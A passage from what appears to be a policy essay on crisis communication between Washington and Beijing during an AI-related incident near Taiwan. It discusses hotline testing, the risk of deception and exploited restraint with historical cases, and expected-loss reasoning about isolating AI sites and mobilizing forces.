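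*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) draws attention to this need for regular contact. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline test it every hour, so each side knows that the equipment works and that somebody is awake. A weekly test of the AI channel, using small real incidents, would also show each government what the other's ordinary failures look like. In the example week, Washington should send the same text through several routes at once, including the embassies and trade officials.

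### Deception, exploitation and delay

A government can use a channel to lie. In 1962 a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, and passed on assurances that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. He may have believed them. Washington should therefore give little weight to a Chinese denial about the outage, and ask for things it can check: the date when the ships will go home, the limits of any closed zones, and a promise not to stop merchant ships. It would find out within days if the answers were false. Even if all of them are, the call is worth making because Washington can use it to send Beijing a message of its own.

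The other side can also exploit restraint. In 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other for weeks at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. American diplomats thought both sides had agreed to leave. The Philippine ships left in June, but China denied there was a deal and kept control of the shoal. Near Taiwan, Beijing could turn an exercise into a blockade while Washington waits for engineers to explain the AI incident.

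That is a good reason to give restraint a time limit and tie it to what the ships do. Washington could keep its carrier where it is until Friday evening, unless China closes the zones around Taiwan's ports without an end date. Meanwhile, it could refuel ships and finish repairs in port, which would let it respond faster without sending anything towards Taiwan. Beijing would see some of this work, so it is less private than copying a laboratory's logs.

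The objection about delay is right for some steps and wrong for others. Suppose the adviser considers waiting six hours before isolating the other AI sites, and thinks a real saboteur would have a one-in-four chance of hitting another site in that time. At a 5% chance of sabotage, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.25 × 49, or about 0.6, but saves only a quarter of a day's disruption, worth about 0.24. The sites should therefore disconnect with no delay beyond the hour allowed for telling Beijing.

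The result is the opposite for mobilizing American forces, where waiting has the lower expected loss. At a 1.7% chance of a blockade, even a delay that lost the whole benefit of mobilizing would have an expected loss of only about 0.02 on the table's figures, compared with about 3.9 for mobilizing needlessly. Someone who thinks those figures undervalue Taiwan can change L and recalculate. Delay is most dangerous for Taiwan, where a late call-up could do far more harm. Its government can shorten that delay beforehand by checking reservists' addresses, storing equipment near where they live, and bringing forward training already scheduled for the following month.
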